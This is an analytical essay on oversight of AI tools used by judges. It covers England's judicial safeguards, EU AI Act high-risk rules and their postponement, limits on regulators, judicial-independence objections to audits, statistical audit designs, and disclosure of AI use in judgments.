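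According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. Pilots have examined how reliable the tools are and how much human checking they need. A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge assesses legal, ethical and security issues before a new product or use goes ahead. The judiciary will keep reviewing its approach as pilots and everyday use reveal new risks.

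Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the statement, which makes this group the "sole route for oversight" of developing, piloting and deploying AI tools. One central group can withdraw a faulty tool from every court at once, which separate local policies can't do. But its chair also leads the judiciary's adoption of AI, so its reviews are not external audits. None of these press accounts mentions a commitment to publish the pilots' results or to let outsiders repeat the tests.

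Birss has disclosed that he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023, and he called the tool "jolly useful". He said he already knew the answer and could recognize an acceptable one. If so, he used the tool without relying on it, though as with Smith, the only evidence is the judge's own account.

Ministers leave policy on judges' use of AI to the judiciary. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Courts*, Sackman (2025) said that the judiciary is constitutionally independent and sets its own AI policies. She added that judges have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, which had gone through a data protection impact assessment. Such an assessment covers risks to personal data and doesn't test whether Copilot changes rulings. A month later, another member of Parliament asked what assessment the government had made of AI tools in the courts. Levitt (2025), in an answer also titled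 *Courts*, referred to the judiciary's own policies and to separate principles for the courts' administrative service, but cited no assessment.

Parliament can also question judges directly. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a House of Lords committee that the plan was "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). That division may be hard to keep. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* describes a Ministry of Justice plan for tools that analyze case material and conduct legal research for criminal judges, but the 2025 guidance doesn't recommend using AI for legal research. The peers could ask Carr about this, but they had no records to check her answers against.

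*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) maps 45 tools in use or development in civil justice. Most tools in civil and family justice have no public evidence that they work, according to *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* (St John's College, Cambridge). The UK government has not committed to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body, so a new outside auditor is unlikely soon (*This week's Tech-law round-up*, Society for Computers & Law).

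### Which court tools the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from published judgments, is not in this category.

Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be on the list. To qualify, a tool must pose no significant risk to people's rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions, or do preparatory work. Software that profiles individuals can't qualify. The table applies these tests to five kinds of tool, though courts have yet to settle most of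 the answers.

| What the tool does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk | Narrow procedural task |
| Polishes reasons the judge has already written | Not high-risk | Improves finished human work |
| Summarizes the parties' arguments | Open to dispute | Preparatory, but an omission could change the outcome |
| Proposes whether to grant a motion | High-risk | Applies the law to the facts |
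| Predicts reoffending from a defendant's record | High-risk or banned, if it counts as AI | Profiles the defendant |

The last row includes a condition because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. It might not cover a fixed points table like the PSA, even though researchers used statistics to choose the points. The ban applies to predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

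The row on summaries is the most important for generative AI. The exemption depends on whether a tool materially influences outcomes, which is nearly the same question as how much judges rely on it. The supplier makes this assessment before selling the tool, when no court has used it and nobody has measured its effect. The supplier also has a financial reason to conclude that the influence is small.

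A chatbot can also fall outside the rules in practice because the high-risk category depends on the supplier's intended use, and OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a tool for deciding cases. A court that adopted it for that purpose could take on a supplier's duties under Article 25, but a judge who uses it privately is unlikely to register anything.

For tools that do count as high-risk, the Act requires much more than US or English rules:

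- The system must record events automatically, and the court must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- A court, as a public authority, must register its use in a public EU database and include a summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.
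- The court must inform people when the system helps make a decision about them. Someone affected by a decision based on its output can also ask for an explanation of the part it played, subject to exceptions in EU or national law.

A six-month retention period for logs may be too short for an appeal. A litigant who first suspects a problem a year after the judgment could find that the court has lawfully deleted the log. The duty to inform covers only natural persons, so it gives a company that loses a contract case no right to notice.

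None of this requires an external audit. The Act lets suppliers of judicial tools assess their own compliance, although it requires an outside body to inspect some other high-risk products.

The duties do not yet apply either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It took effect on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the duties were due to apply. The original Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance, which may include tools that a court installs before the new deadline.

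### How far a European regulator can look

Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires each country to choose a regulator for judicial AI, either its data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions of independence. It also forbids the regulator from affecting the independence of judicial authorities or interfering with them "when acting in their judicial capacity".

Data protection authorities already work under a similar limit. Article 55(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bars them from supervising courts' use of personal data when the courts act in their judicial capacity. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly enough to cover a court that had let a journalist see case documents. UK law has a comparable exclusion. An EU country could therefore put an authority in charge of supervising judicial AI even though that authority is barred from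 supervising how judges handle the data they put into it.

The two laws can probably work together if the regulator concentrates on the supplier. It can demand technical documentation, the data used to train and test the system, and in some circumstances the source code. This is far more than Loomis could obtain when faced with a claim of trade secrecy. A judge's prompts, and the log of what the judge did with a draft, are much more likely to count as judicial activity. If they do, the regulator could establish that a drafting tool makes mistakes but not whether judges catch them.

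The GDPR's preamble suggests one way around this by allowing countries to give supervision of courts' judicial data to special bodies within the judicial system. Such a body could read usage logs with less risk of political interference, but judges would again be supervising judges.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, has published more ambitious advice through its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ). CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a five-member advisory board, recommends regular audits of data and models, and publication of evaluations before courts deploy a tool. It also recommends that civil society and academics help keep judicial AI under constant independent supervision. For drafting tools, the board wants the training data, model and system to be fully auditable and the judiciary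 to supervise their creation.

The advice isn't binding, and practice has been more modest. Top courts in France, Italy, Spain and Estonia joined a pilot of CEPEJ's self-assessment method in September 2024, and began mostly with low-risk projects such as transcribing hearings and sorting cases.

### The argument from judicial independence

The limits on European regulators reflect an argument that judges elsewhere could also make against external audit. It has five steps:

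1. Judges must be able to decide cases without fear of the government, the parties or their own superiors.
2. They therefore need privacy while deliberating, so that they can try out an argument and abandon it.
3. A judge's exchanges with an AI tool are part of deliberation, like private notes or a conversation with a law clerk.
4. An auditor has to read those exchanges or report on how particular judges decide.
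5. Whoever controls the audit can use it to put pressure on judges.

The need for judicial independence is hard to dispute. Senator Grassley's letters about the two withdrawn rulings served the public, but a senator could send the same kind of letter to a judge merely for issuing an unpopular ruling.

Privacy in deliberation also has a good purpose. A judge who expected newspapers to publish every discarded draft would probably write fewer drafts and might avoid testing unpopular arguments. But that privacy has never protected everything a judge does. Bodies such as New York's conduct commission already investigate judges, and they can do so without deciding whether a ruling was correct.

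The comparison with a law clerk holds for only some records. A prompt asking for the weaknesses in a draft reveals a judge's thinking as much as a handwritten note would, but the product's name, version and error rate on test cases do not. Clerks usually advise one judge, while hundreds of judges may use the same software. If it regularly fails to identify one type of defense, it can bias many cases in the same direction, and each appeals court will see only one of them.

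Private suppliers complicate the claim that judges' deliberations must stay secret. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?* summarizes a report in which Natalie Byrom argues that courts and government increasingly rely on privately owned technology by default. If a judge's prompts pass through a company's servers, the court has already accepted that outsiders can handle confidential deliberations under a contract. It could impose similar terms on an auditor. A judge might reply that the company only processes the prompts, whereas an auditor would read them to evaluate the judge.

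The concern about pressure on judges is the most persuasive part of the argument, because published statistics can create that pressure even if the auditor reads nothing confidential. CEPEJ's board lists the profiling of judges as a risk, along with "forum shopping", in which litigants try to get their case before a favorable judge. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behavior. Such a law protects judges from hostile rankings, but it could also obstruct a researcher who wants to know whether some judges accept nearly every AI draft.

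### Auditing a tool without reviewing a decision

An auditor can examine a tool, or its average effect, without asking whether a judge reached the right result in a particular case, which is a matter for the appeals courts. The argument is therefore wrong to assume that every audit must examine individual judges.

An auditor could test a summarizing tool without learning anything new about any judge. The auditor could run the tool on 300 closed motions and compare each summary with the arguments the parties made. If 24 summaries left out an argument, the omission rate would be 8%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

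Measuring the effect on decisions requires the courts' cooperation, but they still don't have to disclose confidential material. Suppose a large court gives judges an AI memo in 2,000 of 4,000 motions, chosen at random. Judges grant 36% of the motions with a memo and 30% of those without one. The memo then changed the result in an estimated 6% of cases or more, with a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference. The auditor needs only the outcome of each motion, which is usually public already, and whether it came with a memo. The court would not have to release prompts, drafts or judges' names.

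Auditors have examined a court in this way before. In 2017 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, published a review of how the EU's Court of Justice managed its cases. The auditors assessed how efficiently cases moved through the court, but not the judgments.

The distinction is harder to maintain for generative AI than for risk scores. Checking whether a memo's citations exist is factual, but deciding whether an omitted argument belonged in the memo requires legal judgment. An auditor who answered to a ministry and made that decision would be telling judges what the law is. The audit could avoid this by counting only omissions that need no legal judgment, or by asking retired judges to classify the rest.

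Average figures can also be used to pressure judges. A government that wanted fewer people released on bail could commission an audit of one court, publicize how often its judges override recommendations to detain, and demand an explanation. The judges could feel threatened even though the auditor had read nothing private. Safeguards therefore have to cover who chooses the courts and questions, and who pays for the audit. A government would find it harder to use an auditor this way if the auditor had a fixed budget and published its plan before seeing any results.

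JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform organization, counts openness to scrutiny among the core goals of a justice system. The English steering group protects judges from political pressure but gives the public little to scrutinize. If an outside body ran tests like the two above and published the results, it would add that scrutiny, and the group would keep its power to approve tools.

### Should each judgment disclose AI use?

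Disclosure in the judgment would reach the people the decision affects, who may never hear of a general audit. The best justification for disclosure is the right to respond, which the *Loomis* court recognized for information used in sentencing. If an AI memo introduces a fact or precedent that neither side mentioned, the parties have a similar interest in answering it before the judge rules.

Another reason is fairness between judges and everyone else in the courtroom. England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, published recommendations on AI in court documents on October 29, 2026. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would have to declare any such use. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that judges' own use was outside the council's terms of reference.

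Judges can argue that witnesses are a special case because a witness statement is supposed to contain what the witness remembers. The Civil Justice Council treated lawyers' written arguments differently and rejected a general duty to declare AI use, according to Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. A judgment resembles a written argument in that readers can test its reasons, wherever they came from. Judges also don't disclose which paragraphs of a judgment began as a clerk's memo.

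Readers might learn very little from a general notice that AI was used. Suppose AI plays some part in 600 of a court's 1,000 rulings, often through a feature in a legal database, and changes the result in 20. If all 600 carry a notice, AI will have changed the result in only one in 30 of them. A rule that requires a notice only on rulings written entirely by AI, as in the California pilots, might cover none of the 20.

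Notices could also discourage honesty. Losing parties would look for grounds of appeal in rulings where the judge disclosed AI use, so a careful judge who discloses it might face more challenges than a careless one who doesn't. Some judges would unknowingly give false information, as Neals would have done before he learned that his intern had used ChatGPT. Without a log, nobody could check whether a notice was accurate.

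A better rule would base disclosure on what the tool produced. The Civil Justice Council's idea of influence includes affecting which material somebody selects or how they evaluate it, even if the AI writes none of the text. That is close to reliance, but judges can't reliably certify that they weren't influenced, because people tend to underestimate how much advice affects them. Judges do know whether they received a score, a recommended outcome or draft reasons, and a court's log could confirm it. They could disclose those outputs, but not transcription or spell-checking, and show the parties any new fact or precedent in time for them to respond.

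CEPEJ's board describes a drafting process that would make such a disclosure more informative. The software generates no text until the judge has entered the essential points of the decision in a template. It then drafts from standardized prompts, and somebody checks that the draft matches the judge's points. If the court kept the dated template, the judgment could state that the judge had settled those points before the AI drafted the text, and an authorized reviewer could confirm this without publishing the template. The template would not rule out earlier AI influence, because the judge might have read an AI summary of the case before settling the points.
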